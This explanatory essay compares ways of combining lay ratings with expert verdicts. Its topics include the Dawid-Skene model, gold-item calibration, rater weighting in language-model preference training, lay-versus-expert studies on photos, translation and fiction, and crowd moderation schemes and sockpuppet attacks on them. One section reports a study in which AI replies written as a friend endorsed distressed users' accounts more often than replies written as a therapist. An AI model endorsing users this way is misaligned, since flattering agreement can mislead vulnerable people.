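Reliability is hard to estimate for raters who label only a few items. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If a rater's three labels all match the consensus, her estimated accuracy may be 100%, which makes her log-odds weight infinite. Pullin and colleagues start each row of each rater's matrix with the equivalent of roughly eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. If the true classes were known, three correct labels out of three would then give an estimate of 7.8/11, or 71%. Another version of the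 model pulls each rater's matrix towards the group's overall pattern, and they cite work from 2018 in which this generally improved predictions.

### Item difficulty, harsh raters and numerical scores

The Dawid-Skene model treats all items of the same class as equally hard. Han and colleagues tested that assumption on several thousand dental X-rays, which the same five dentists had checked for early decay. The dentists agreed surprisingly little on the X-rays where at least one of them saw decay, and they differed widely in how often they saw it. Error matrices can represent a dentist who sees decay everywhere, but they can't represent a blurred X-ray that misleads several dentists at once. Han and colleagues therefore borrowed from educational testing, where statisticians have long separated the ability of the candidate from the difficulty of the question. In their model,

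probability of a correct label = λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(−δ(α − β)))

Here α is the rater's ability, with separate values for items whose true label is yes and no. Each item has a difficulty β, a sharpness δ with which it separates better raters from worse ones, and a chance λ of being guessed right. With δ = 1 and no guessing, a rater of ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, 50% of the time at difficulty 2 and 27% of the time at difficulty 3. Because the model accounts for difficulty, a rater who mostly labels hard items no longer looks careless. But it also adds three unknowns per item, often with only five labels to estimate them from, so the results depend more on the model's starting assumptions.

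For scores on a scale, the natural model treats each score as the true value plus the rater's usual offset plus random error, whose typical size σ varies by rater. Snow and colleagues used this model for their ratings of headlines. One subtracts the offset and, if errors are independent, weights the rater by 1/σ². A rater whose scores typically miss by half a point gets four times the weight of one whose scores miss by a full point. The weighted average of their scores has a mean squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the plain average.

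Correcting for harshness matters most when different people rate different items. A harsh member who scores every answer lowers all the averages equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but if she scores only 40 of them, those 40 drop unfairly. Without an answer key, though, the scores show only which members are harsher than others, so they would not reveal that every member of a forum was a point too generous.

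### Calibration on gold items

The forum can use the 300 answers its doctors have already judged as gold items. It can then count how often each member called an unsafe answer safe, instead of inferring the error matrices. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that counting errors on items with known labels supplies the error rates for the best possible vote, while Dawid-Skene approximates that vote without those labels.

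To calibrate their raters, Snow and colleagues estimated how often each one gave each label to items with each reference label, then weighted every vote by the logarithm of the resulting likelihood ratio. Someone who was right less than half the time received a negative weight, so a "yes" from that person counted towards "no". Averaged over groups of two to ten raters, the correction raised accuracy by 4.0% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and by 3.4% on deciding which of two events came first. On the emotion scores, correcting for each rater's offset and spread improved the correlation with experts by only 0.6%.

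These gains are probably close to the most that calibration could have achieved on those tasks. Snow and colleagues tested calibration by holding out 5% of the items at a time and using the gold labels for the other 95%. A project with expert labels for that many of its items would have little need for lay raters.

With fewer gold items, the weights become very uncertain. Many of the raters in the sentence task labelled only 20 items each. If someone gets 16 of 20 gold items right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, so their log-odds weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. This keeps a lucky streak from dominating the vote, since even a perfect record counts for only five times as much as a record of 60%. It also keeps the forum from taking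 full advantage of a member who really is outstanding.

If most members wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds, a few gold items on colds will expose the error. No amount of unlabelled data would do so, because the members' agreement would hide it. Snow and colleagues cite a 2004 review of models for diagnostic tests, by Paul Albert and Lori Dodd, which found shortcomings in methods that work without a gold standard and stressed the importance of having one. The forum could combine the two approaches by fixing the classes of the 300 gold items at the doctors' verdicts and using EM to estimate the rest. It could also select members in advance by testing their knowledge, as some fact-checking schemes do.

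### How much weighting adds to a plain vote

The gain from weighting depends mainly on how bad the worst raters are. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated 12 raters labelling 1,500 items yes or no. Five raters were right 85% to 97% of the time, five 58% to 72%, and two "adversarial" raters 35% to 50%. In a second version, Beskorovainyi replaced the two adversarial raters with mediocre ones. The table gives the share of items each method labelled correctly, averaged over 60 runs.

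| Raters | Labels per item | Plain majority | Simple weights | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adversarial | 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| Two adversarial | 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| Two adversarial | 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| None adversarial | 3 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| None adversarial | 5 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| None adversarial | 7 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.2% |

Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by six to seven points with adversarial raters and by 3.0 to 3.5 points without them. With seven labels per item, a three-point gain halves the errors. Five labels combined by Dawid-Skene were also slightly more accurate than seven combined by majority vote, so the method saves money. When raters missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, the gain grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points, because error matrices, unlike vote counts, can correct for that pattern.

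The simple weights had almost no effect, although Beskorovainyi had used them in a working system for price statistics. Every rater started with a weight of 1, which rose by 0.1 each time the rater agreed with the weighted verdict and fell by 0.1 each time they disagreed, within limits of 0 and 2. A rater who agrees 60% of the time gains an average of 0.02 per item and reaches the upper limit after about 50 items, as do the excellent raters. Once nearly everyone has a weight of 2, the weighted vote is a majority vote again. Many home-made reputation scores that add a point for agreement and subtract one for disagreement could fail in the same way.

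The simulation favours Dawid-Skene because the simulated raters err independently and find all items equally hard, as the model assumes. Dalvi and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of real labels. Three came from a competition in judging whether documents were relevant to a topic, and three from the tasks of Snow and colleagues. On two of the document sets, the majority vote made many more errors than EM or the eigenvector method. On the third document set and one of Snow's tasks, the majority vote was the most accurate or tied for most accurate. The eigenvector method had the fewest errors overall on both the document sets and Snow's tasks.

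In one document set, even weights calculated from the true answers did worse than some methods that had no answer key. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to the many raters who were close to guessing, because knowing their true accuracy was of little use. They also simulated crowds in which a third of the raters were right 90% of the time, a third guessed and a third were wrong 90% of the time. The majority vote was wrong on almost half the items. EM also had a very high error rate when raters labelled few items each, but became competitive when the busiest raters labelled many.

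Researchers disagree about how widely weighting helps. Han and colleagues write that a rating model beats simpler methods on every task where people use such models. But *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which the majority vote beat Dawid-Skene and a related model when 10 to 20 fairly good raters labelled each item. Both results can be right, because the majority verdict of that many good, independent raters is already almost always correct. Weighting can then add little accuracy, and mistakes in the estimated weights can easily remove more than it adds. Weighting helps most when there are few labels per item, the raters differ greatly in reliability, and each has labelled enough items to show how reliable they are.

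### Weighting raters when training language models

Developers of language models use lay ratings on a large scale. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developers train the model to produce answers more like the chosen ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the practice, notes that the basic method assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences. A common refinement gives each rater j a parameter βⱼ. If r is the shared quality score of an answer,

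probability that rater j prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−βⱼ(r_A − r_B)))

When A is better by one unit, a rater with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time and a rater with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. The more accurate rater's choices therefore influence the estimated scores more.

Huang, Zong and colleagues applied Dawid-Skene to the same problem in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026). They object that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote between two answers exactly like a 5–0 vote. Their method fits an error matrix for each rater with three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie), uses EM to find the most probable true preference, and drops the comparisons that come out as ties. A rater's reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal, and each remaining comparison is weighted by how strongly the reliable raters agree on it. With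 the published settings, this weighting is mild, giving a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of comparisons. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 that they used has 11,824. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so they treated all the labels listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The table shows the percentage of contests, judged by an AI, in which a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method, beat an older version of GPT-4.

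| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2, plain vote | AlpacaEval 2, weighted | Arena-Hard, plain vote | Arena-Hard, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 35.6 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 50.8 | 52.0 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

Seven of the eight results improved, by one to three points, and one got slightly worse. Some gains were much larger with another training method, SimPO, but the largest came where training without weighting had made the model worse. SimPO training on HelpSteer2 lowered Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9 to 6.1 without weighting, and to 26.1 with it.

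The experiment doesn't settle whether the gains came from knowing which raters to trust. When Huang and colleagues removed the reliability estimates and kept only the weighting by agreement, nearly all of the improvement for Llama on MultiPref disappeared. But the reliability estimates also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so the weighted model trained on about 19% fewer comparisons. Dropping the most contested comparisons might alone have produced much of the gain. Huang and colleagues' method did beat a filter that removed labels the raters felt unsure about, but that filter removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer test would drop the same number of comparisons as their method did, choosing those with the closest unweighted votes.

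The low reliability scores are also hard to interpret. The MultiPref raters averaged 0.65, and Huang and colleagues found that those below 0.4 had mostly labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Even with plenty of labels, a rater who chooses at random will score low, but so may one who consistently prefers short answers when most raters prefer long ones. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be the correct answer. If so, the score measures distance from the majority's taste as well as carelessness, and weighting by it gives people with unusual tastes less say in how the model behaves.

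## The view that non-experts judge something other than what experts judge

Averaging and reliability weighting both assume that the forum's members and its doctors judge the same thing, and that the members are just less accurate. Defenders of expert review reject this assumption because they think training changes what a person notices. When an answer recommends ibuprofen for a headache, a doctor looks for a warning to people on blood thinners, while a member without training notices only that the sentence is clear and friendly. In their view, adding a thousand more untrained members would not help, because they would notice the same things.

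Let E be the average score an endless supply of experts would give an item, and L the average an endless supply of lay raters would give it. If single lay ratings scatter around L with variance σ² and their errors are unrelated, the average of k lay ratings misses E by a mean squared error of

average of (L − E)² + σ²/k

Adding raters reduces only the random error in the crowd's average rating, not the systematic difference between non-experts and experts. If that difference is large, a bigger crowd's average will be more precise but still far from the expert judgment.

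### Photographers and blurred backgrounds

Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *KonIQ-10k*, came close to measuring the first term for photographs. While collecting crowd ratings of technical quality for a public set of 10,073 images, they also asked 11 freelance photographers to rate separate test images. All the photographers and at least 592 crowd workers rated 187 of these. The researchers put the scores on a 100-point scale, adjusted the crowd's scores to the photographers' range, and averaged increasing numbers of crowd ratings per image. The typical distance between the crowd's and photographers' averages soon levelled off at 11.35 points and did not fall further with up to 120 ratings per image.

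Some of that distance is noise in the expert standard, because an average of only 11 photographers is typically off by about 6.6 points. Squared errors add, so removing this noise leaves √(11.35² − 6.63²), or roughly 9 points, which would remain however many raters were added to either group. If the two groups shared a standard, about 95% of the crowd's averages would fall within the photographers' margin of error, but only 73% did. The crowd was extremely consistent with itself, though, with a correlation of 0.973 between the image rankings of random halves.

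The crowd scored 27 images clearly lower than the photographers did, and 11 of those had a shallow depth of field, which keeps the subject sharp and blurs the rest. Crowd workers treated the blur as a defect, while photographers saw it as an artistic effect that did not detract from the picture. Weighting raters by reliability without an answer key would make this worse, because a crowd worker who judged these pictures as a photographer would disagree with the majority and be given less weight.

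Some workers may have marked down lens blur because the crowd's instructions listed it among the faults to consider. However, Hosu and colleagues kept only workers who matched the photographers on more than 70% of test questions, so an unscreened crowd would probably have differed more from them.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers had the same problem in their annual competition, WMT. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-judge leading entries from 2020, along with several human translations. Three translators marked each segment (roughly, a sentence), highlighting every error they found and labelling its type and severity. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1, a minor punctuation error for 0.1 and a completely garbled segment for 25. A system's score was its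 average number of error points.

Freitag and colleagues also collected scores on a 0-to-6 scale from a separate group of professionals and from crowd workers. Both groups could see the original text. The table gives rank correlations with the error-marking order, calculated from each system's published averages.

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, scores from 0 to 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
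| Crowd workers, scores from 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| The competition's own ratings | 0.43 | −0.05 |

The bottom row is the famous result, but it is weak evidence about lay raters. The competition had used researchers and translators for German and crowd workers for Chinese, and the crowd workers compared each entry with a reference translation without seeing the Chinese. The middle row is a fairer test, in which the crowd did well on German and badly on Chinese.

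For Chinese, the crowd barely distinguished human translations from machine ones. The professionals rated both human translations at least 0.26 points above the best machine translation. The crowd ranked them second and seventh of ten, with only 0.12 points separating the top eight. With one crowd rating for each of 2,000 segments, most random error should cancel, so a lead as large as the one the professionals found should have been visible.

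One of the German human translations was a paraphrase in which linguists had moved as far from the usual wording as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, below two machine translations, and the competition's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check, but the group that ranked the paraphrase last included translators.

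These results describe the translation systems of 2020, but their lasting effect was on how researchers evaluate translation. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), error marking by experts became the usual gold standard in WMT's contests for automatic scoring methods. In 2022, Google supplied 11 professional translators for German and Chinese, and the translation company Unbabel supplied four for Russian. In the 2021 study, agreement between pairs of professionals using this method was only 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, though it was lower still with simpler scales.

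### Fiction readers with and without training

Trained and untrained readers disagree in a consistent direction about literary quality, even though they have no original to check it against, as translators do. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same task from the same instructions and sample passages. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

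Readers then saw pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage or, when also shown the author's original, the one closer to it in style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passages.

| Comparison with human text | Trained writers: odds ratio | Trained writers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
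|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closeness of style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness of style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than the percentages do. Each ratio divides the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one. When trained writers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, those odds are 74/26 and 26/74, so the odds ratio is about 8.

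The first row is the experiment's best evidence that the two groups were judging different things. The writers chose the AI 27% of the time. If general readers had judged the same quality with more random error, their rate would have been closer to 50%, but not above it. They chose the AI 57% of the time, with a confidence interval that excludes 50%, even though they agreed poorly among themselves (kappas of 0.08 to 0.26 across the tasks, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the writers). On closeness of style, general readers had no significant preference, which is equally consistent with noise and with a different standard.

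Fine-tuning reversed the writers' verdict, and both groups then preferred the AI passages. A program that detects AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between detection scores and readers' choices for prompted passages, and almost none of it for fine-tuned ones. The writers seem to have objected to flaws that fine-tuning removed. How much lay and expert readers disagree therefore depends on what they are judging as well as who they are. If a forum's members agree with its doctors about answers written by people, they may still disagree about answers written by AI.

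*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar findings but is not a replication. It has the same 28 writers, 50 authors, 240 pairs of passages and ethics approval number as the October 2025 paper, so the writers' verdicts in the two papers count as one result. It also has 131 lay judges, as the earlier paper did until a revision in March 2026 raised the number to 516. The larger sample changed one conclusion. With 131 lay judges, their preference for fine-tuned text could not be distinguished from the writers', but with 516 it was clearly stronger.

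The January paper adds the readers' reasons for their judgments. Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the syntax, and they quoted more lines as evidence. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The two groups' criteria didn't differ completely, since one of the writers admitted in an interview to having looked mainly for readability. The passages were also too short to test judgments of plot or structure, where training might matter more.

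### Supportive replies and five-star products

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people in distress, where a preference could do harm, unlike a preference for a short story. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two AI judges checked the replies for several behaviours, including endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame. Endorsement was 13 percentage points more common in replies written as a friend than in those written as a therapist.

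Lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference fell within the half-point margin that Chi and colleagues had set in advance for equivalence. Collecting more ratings would only confirm that the replies seem equally helpful, because helpfulness ratings don't measure endorsement.

The lay raters also received a checklist that did ask about endorsement. A majority vote of roughly three lay raters per reply caught 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Where both clinical raters had marked endorsement absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

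Lay people may still be able to see endorsement, since a panel of three would miss a lot through noise alone. The consistency of a single lay rating was 0.08, which the Spearman-Brown formula raises to only about 0.21 for three raters and 0.68 for 25, so a larger crowd might find most of the missing cases. The two clinical raters agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.40), and the lay average matched their average about as well (0.41). Endorsement also isn't always bad, since some of these users may really have been wronged, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether any reply did harm.

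Shoppers' ratings give clearer evidence because laboratory tests provide the standard. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. In CU Boulder's own account of the study, *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), de Langhe says the higher-rated of two products has a 57% chance of also performing better in tests, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, found the same weak relation.

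The gap between user ratings and test scores is partly noise, since many products had too few ratings for a stable average, and partly shared error, since users rated expensive products and premium brands higher than others with equal test scores. The average ratings also failed to predict resale prices, which ought to be higher for products that last.

Buyers here lack evidence, which is a different problem from lacking training. Someone who owns one smoke alarm can report that it was easy to install and has never gone off while they were cooking. They can't tell whether it would detect a fire faster than another model, and neither could an engineer who had only bought one for the kitchen.

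### The reply that lay readers have their own taste

All of this treats the expert's answer as the right one, and for fiction that is open to dispute. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that averaging literary ratings wrongly treats differences in taste as noise. They combined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. They start from the idea that a reader j values text i at

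U_j(i) = sum over features f of w_jf × x_if

where x_if is how much of feature f the text has and w_jf is how much the reader cares about it. In practice they trained a more flexible model to predict each reader's preferences, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most to the predictions. Two groups emerged. One, mostly lay readers, responded to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, responded to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story.

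The grouping is suggestive, but none of the five collections had both lay readers and critics. Business students rated film synopses, Mechanical Turk workers rated another set of stories, and critics rated others, on different scales. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what they read. The reasons that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected are better evidence because both groups read the same passages, and they support the same conclusion.

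The formula also separates two kinds of disagreement. A lay reader may know about a feature and give it little weight, or may not know that it is there. Telling the reader about the feature and asking again can show which. Someone who learns that Wallace wrote long sentences on purpose may still dislike them, and no expert can show that this is a mistake. A forum member who learns that an answer omits a dangerous drug interaction will almost certainly stop recommending it, because that member already cared about safety and had missed the problem.

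For a publisher who wants to know what will sell, the 516 general readers are a better standard than the 28 writers. Shoppers' ratings are likewise good evidence of whether owners enjoy using a product. But a preference for smooth prose doesn't make a mistranslated sentence accurate, and a popular bike helmet protects no better for being popular. Even in the fiction experiment, taste covers only one of the two questions. Which passage is better written may be up to the reader, but which one sounds more like Wallace is a question about Wallace. (Who has the authority to set the standard when experts themselves disagree is a further problem.)

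### Where lay raters and experts diverge

The clearest warning sign that non-experts are judging something other than what experts judge is that they don't have access to the evidence needed for the verdict. It may be in a laboratory report, a patient's list of medicines or a language the rater can't read. This kind of divergence is often the easiest to reduce, because someone can supply the evidence. For example, a forum could show the official list of interactions next to each answer that names a drug, so that members could check for missing warnings.

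Giving non-experts information helps less when a deliberate choice looks like a fault. A photographer who has seen thousands of blurred backgrounds recognises the blur as a technique, and a translator knows how far a free translation can stray before it becomes wrong. Explaining the technique would help non-experts with obvious cases, but borderline ones would still take practice to judge.

Averaging does the most damage when the flaw itself makes an item more attractive. For example, raters may find a reply supportive because it takes the user's side. If most raters choose wrongly as a result, a larger crowd will do worse than a small one.

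Experts and non-experts also tend to disagree more as the work improves. Freitag and colleagues note that quick scores from inexperienced raters can be informative when translations are poor, because anyone can spot a garbled sentence. In better translations, most of the remaining errors take a specialist to find. The forum's members may therefore be good at removing the worst tenth of answers but poor at choosing between the best two. The forum could test this on the 300 answers that the doctors have already judged by comparing members' ratings with the doctors' separately for weak and strong answers.

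## The view that lay ratings should predict the verdicts of a few experts

The forum can also fit a model to the 300 answers that both groups have judged, then use members' votes to predict how the doctors would have judged the other 4,700. This mixed approach can work even if members are wrong or judge something different from the doctors, as long as their votes vary with the doctors' verdicts in some regular way. If members score every answer a point too high, the model subtracts the point. But if they approve answers that omit a drug warning exactly as often as answers that include it, no model can tell from their votes whether the warning is missing.

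### Virtual moderation

In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this approach for online discussions and called it virtual moderation. He wanted discussions to have the quality a trusted moderator could give them, without the moderator having to read every comment.

In his scheme, readers vote on comments as usual, and the moderator judges a small share of them. Each judged comment becomes a training example, with the readers' votes as the input and the moderator's decision as the output. A model trained on these examples predicts what the moderator would decide about every other comment, and the site uses the predictions to show or hide comments. The moderator's later decisions also become training examples. In the long run, the site could predict each reader's judgments the same way and show them their own version of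 the discussion.

A simple model for the medical forum would be

log-odds that the doctors approve an answer = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where vⱼ is 1 if member j approved the answer, −1 if she rejected it and 0 if she didn't vote. The forum chooses b and the weights to fit the doctors' verdicts on the 300 answers. Calibration on gold items uses the same verdicts but scores each member separately, so two friends who always vote together count twice. A model fitted to all the votes at once can treat them as one voter.

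A member who is reliably wrong becomes useful under this scheme. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, measure how informative a rater is by (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time scores 0.64, as does one who is right 10% of the time, but one who is right 60% of the time scores only 0.04. As in calibration on gold items, a member who keeps approving antibiotics for colds gets a negative weight, so his approval counts against whatever he approves.

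Someone has to know whether to take a rater's verdicts at face value or reverse them. Ghosh and colleagues prove that ratings alone can't do better than a random guess if nothing is known about the raters. In their model, it is enough to identify one person who is right more than half the time, even if nobody knows how much more. This requirement replaces the usual assumption that most raters are better than chance. A doctor is an obvious candidate for that one person.

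The forum has too few verdicts to estimate a weight for each member. If it has 2,000 members and each answer gets ten votes, the 300 judged answers have 3,000 votes in total, or an average of 1.5 per member. The model would need coarser inputs, such as the share of members who approved an answer. Christiano suggested counting votes from high-reputation users as one such input, while still using the moderator's decisions as the standard.

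Coppola (2020), in *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale*, made much the same proposal for social networks and search engines. A model would be trained to predict editors' ratings from users' ratings, and the platform would remove a message if the editors had rejected it or the model predicted with enough confidence that they would. Coppola had built only a first version, which counted how often users flagged each message and moved the most flagged ones up the editors' queue. A full version would need editors to judge some unflagged messages too, because a model trained only on flagged ones would learn little about the rest.

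Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Moderating with the Mob* by having ordinary users judge the truth of news articles in real time, and the results were discouraging. Machine-learning models built on information from those users also fell short of professional fact-checkers, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact-Check Fake News in Real Time?* from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

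### Fake accounts with a voting pattern

In the online discussion of Christiano's proposal, a reader described a way to abuse it. An attacker opens several accounts under different names (sockpuppets) and finds or posts comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The attacker votes on those comments in a fixed pattern, with the first account always voting up, the second always voting down, and so on. The model learns to associate this pattern with hidden comments. To silence someone, the attacker then repeats the pattern on that person's comment.

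Christiano replied that some learning algorithms are guaranteed to predict nearly as accurately, on average over any fixed series of comments, as if they had ignored every sockpuppet from the start. But the attacker can also add comments to the series. If the pattern appears on 90 junk answers and 10 good ones, a model that hides all 100 is right 90% of the time. A model that ignored the pattern might do worse if honest members never voted on the junk.

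Christiano argued that the total harm would still be no greater than if the attacker had posted the junk without the voting pattern. He conceded that the scheme gives people more reason to post junk that is hard to detect, and called this a significant problem. The objection still seems right to me, because the attacker wants to hide ten particular answers and doesn't care about the forum's average accuracy.

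Several defences make the attack harder. If the doctors judge a random 6% of answers, the attacker has to post about 330 junk answers to get 20 of them into the training data. Christiano suggested admitting people through existing friendships and asking outsiders to pay a modest fee or prove their identity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed in 2015 that people bet on what moderators would decide. Each commenter would place an opening bet that the moderators would approve the comment, and a spammer would lose that bet every time.

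### Finding a reliable minority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, analyse a much worse case, in which most raters may be colluding to deceive the forum. There are n raters and m items, and each item has a true quality between 0 and 1, which is the expert's rating with any random error removed. At least a share α of the raters are reliable, but nobody knows which ones. The organiser assigns each rater about k random items, and the expert then rates about k₀ items. The aim is to find the best share β of the items, for example the best tenth.

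When reliable raters are a minority, it is impossible to identify them without the expert's ratings. Suppose the forum has 300 reliable members and two organised groups of 300 among its 1,000 members. Each organised group copies the way the reliable members rate but applies its own shuffle to the answers, so that all its members give answer 17, for example, the kind of ratings that answer 802 deserves. Within each of the three groups, members agree equally well and deviate by equal amounts from their group's pattern, so no number of ratings would show which group is honest.

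A few expert ratings are enough to identify the honest group. Each group's votes imply a list of the best 500 of the 5,000 answers. If a false list comes from a random shuffle, only about a tenth of the answers on it will be among the true best 500. A doctor who reads 20 answers from a false list will therefore find about two that belong there, while most of 20 answers from the honest group's list will belong. If reliable raters were a majority, the honest group could be identified by size alone, because no other group could be as large.

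Steinhardt and colleagues assume that reliable raters make independent errors and roughly share the expert's ordering. Write rⱼ for the true quality of item j and Aᵢⱼ for the rating that rater i would give it on average. For any two items with rⱼ at least as large as rₕ, a reliable rater must satisfy

rⱼ − rₕ ≤ L × (Aᵢⱼ − Aᵢₕ) + ε₀

If the expert thinks one item much better than another, a reliable rater must also tend to rate it higher. The number L allows for weak raters. Someone who labels items good (1) or bad (0) and is right 60% of the time gives good items an average of 0.6 and bad ones 0.4. The true gap of 1 is five times the 0.2 gap in the ratings, so L is 5. Harsh and lenient raters both qualify. The unreliable raters can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave.

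This assumption partly answers the objection that lay people and experts judge different things. The method can still work if most of the forum's members are rating friendliness, but it needs a minority, perhaps the nurses and long-term patients, who rank the answers roughly as a doctor would.

### Clustering the raters and checking the clusters

Reliable raters should form one large cluster, because they broadly agree on which items are best. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. For example, if a fifth of the raters are reliable, the expert has at most five clusters to check.

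Comparing raters two at a time won't reveal the clusters. If two members each rate 20 random answers out of 5,000, they have on average 0.08 answers in common. The method therefore works on the whole table of ratings at once, with a row for each rater, a column for each item and a zero for every missing rating. It looks for a second table M in which an entry near 1 means that the item belongs among that rater's favourites. It chooses M to make

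sum over all i and j of Aᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

as large as possible, where Aᵢⱼ is now the rating that rater i actually gave. Three limits apply to M:

- Every entry lies between 0 and 1.
- No row adds up to more than βm, so each rater gets only as many favourites as the final list has places. A spammer who gives top marks to half the items gains no extra influence over people who praise a tenth of them.
- The nuclear norm of M is at most (2 / (αε)) × √(αβnm), where ε is the error the organiser will tolerate.

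The third limit clusters the raters. In an ideal table, all reliable raters have the same favourites, so their rows are identical and that part of the table has rank 1 (every row is a multiple of a single pattern). Limiting the rank directly makes the calculation very hard, but the nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of all the patterns in the table, is a workable substitute. When the norm is small, the rows have to reuse a few patterns, and a rater's missing ratings in effect come from other raters with the same pattern.

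The expert rates a random set of items after everyone else has finished, so the colluders can't adapt to those ratings. The method scores each row of M by adding up the expert's ratings of the items that row selects, then averages the αn rows with the highest scores. It then draws a list of items at random, weighted by that average. If the list does noticeably worse than the average on a second set of expert ratings, the method draws again.

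### A constant workload with very large constants

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, when there are as many raters as items, reliable raters match the expert on average and

k ≥ C₁ / (βα³ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ C₂ × ln(1 / (αβε)) / (βε²)

the method has at least a 99% chance of finding a list of the right length whose average quality is at most ε below that of the best possible list. C₁ and C₂ are fixed numbers that the theorem leaves unspecified. Neither formula contains the number of items. A forum with a million answers would need no more expert ratings than one with a hundred thousand, and no more from each member, provided its membership grew in step.

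The table shows the two workloads when the aim is to find the best tenth, with C₁ and C₂ set to 1 for illustration.

| Reliable share α | Tolerated error ε | Ratings per member | Expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 50,000 | about 1,150 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 800,000 | about 5,300 |
| 20% | 0.2 | about 780,000 | about 1,400 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 12,500,000 | about 6,200 |

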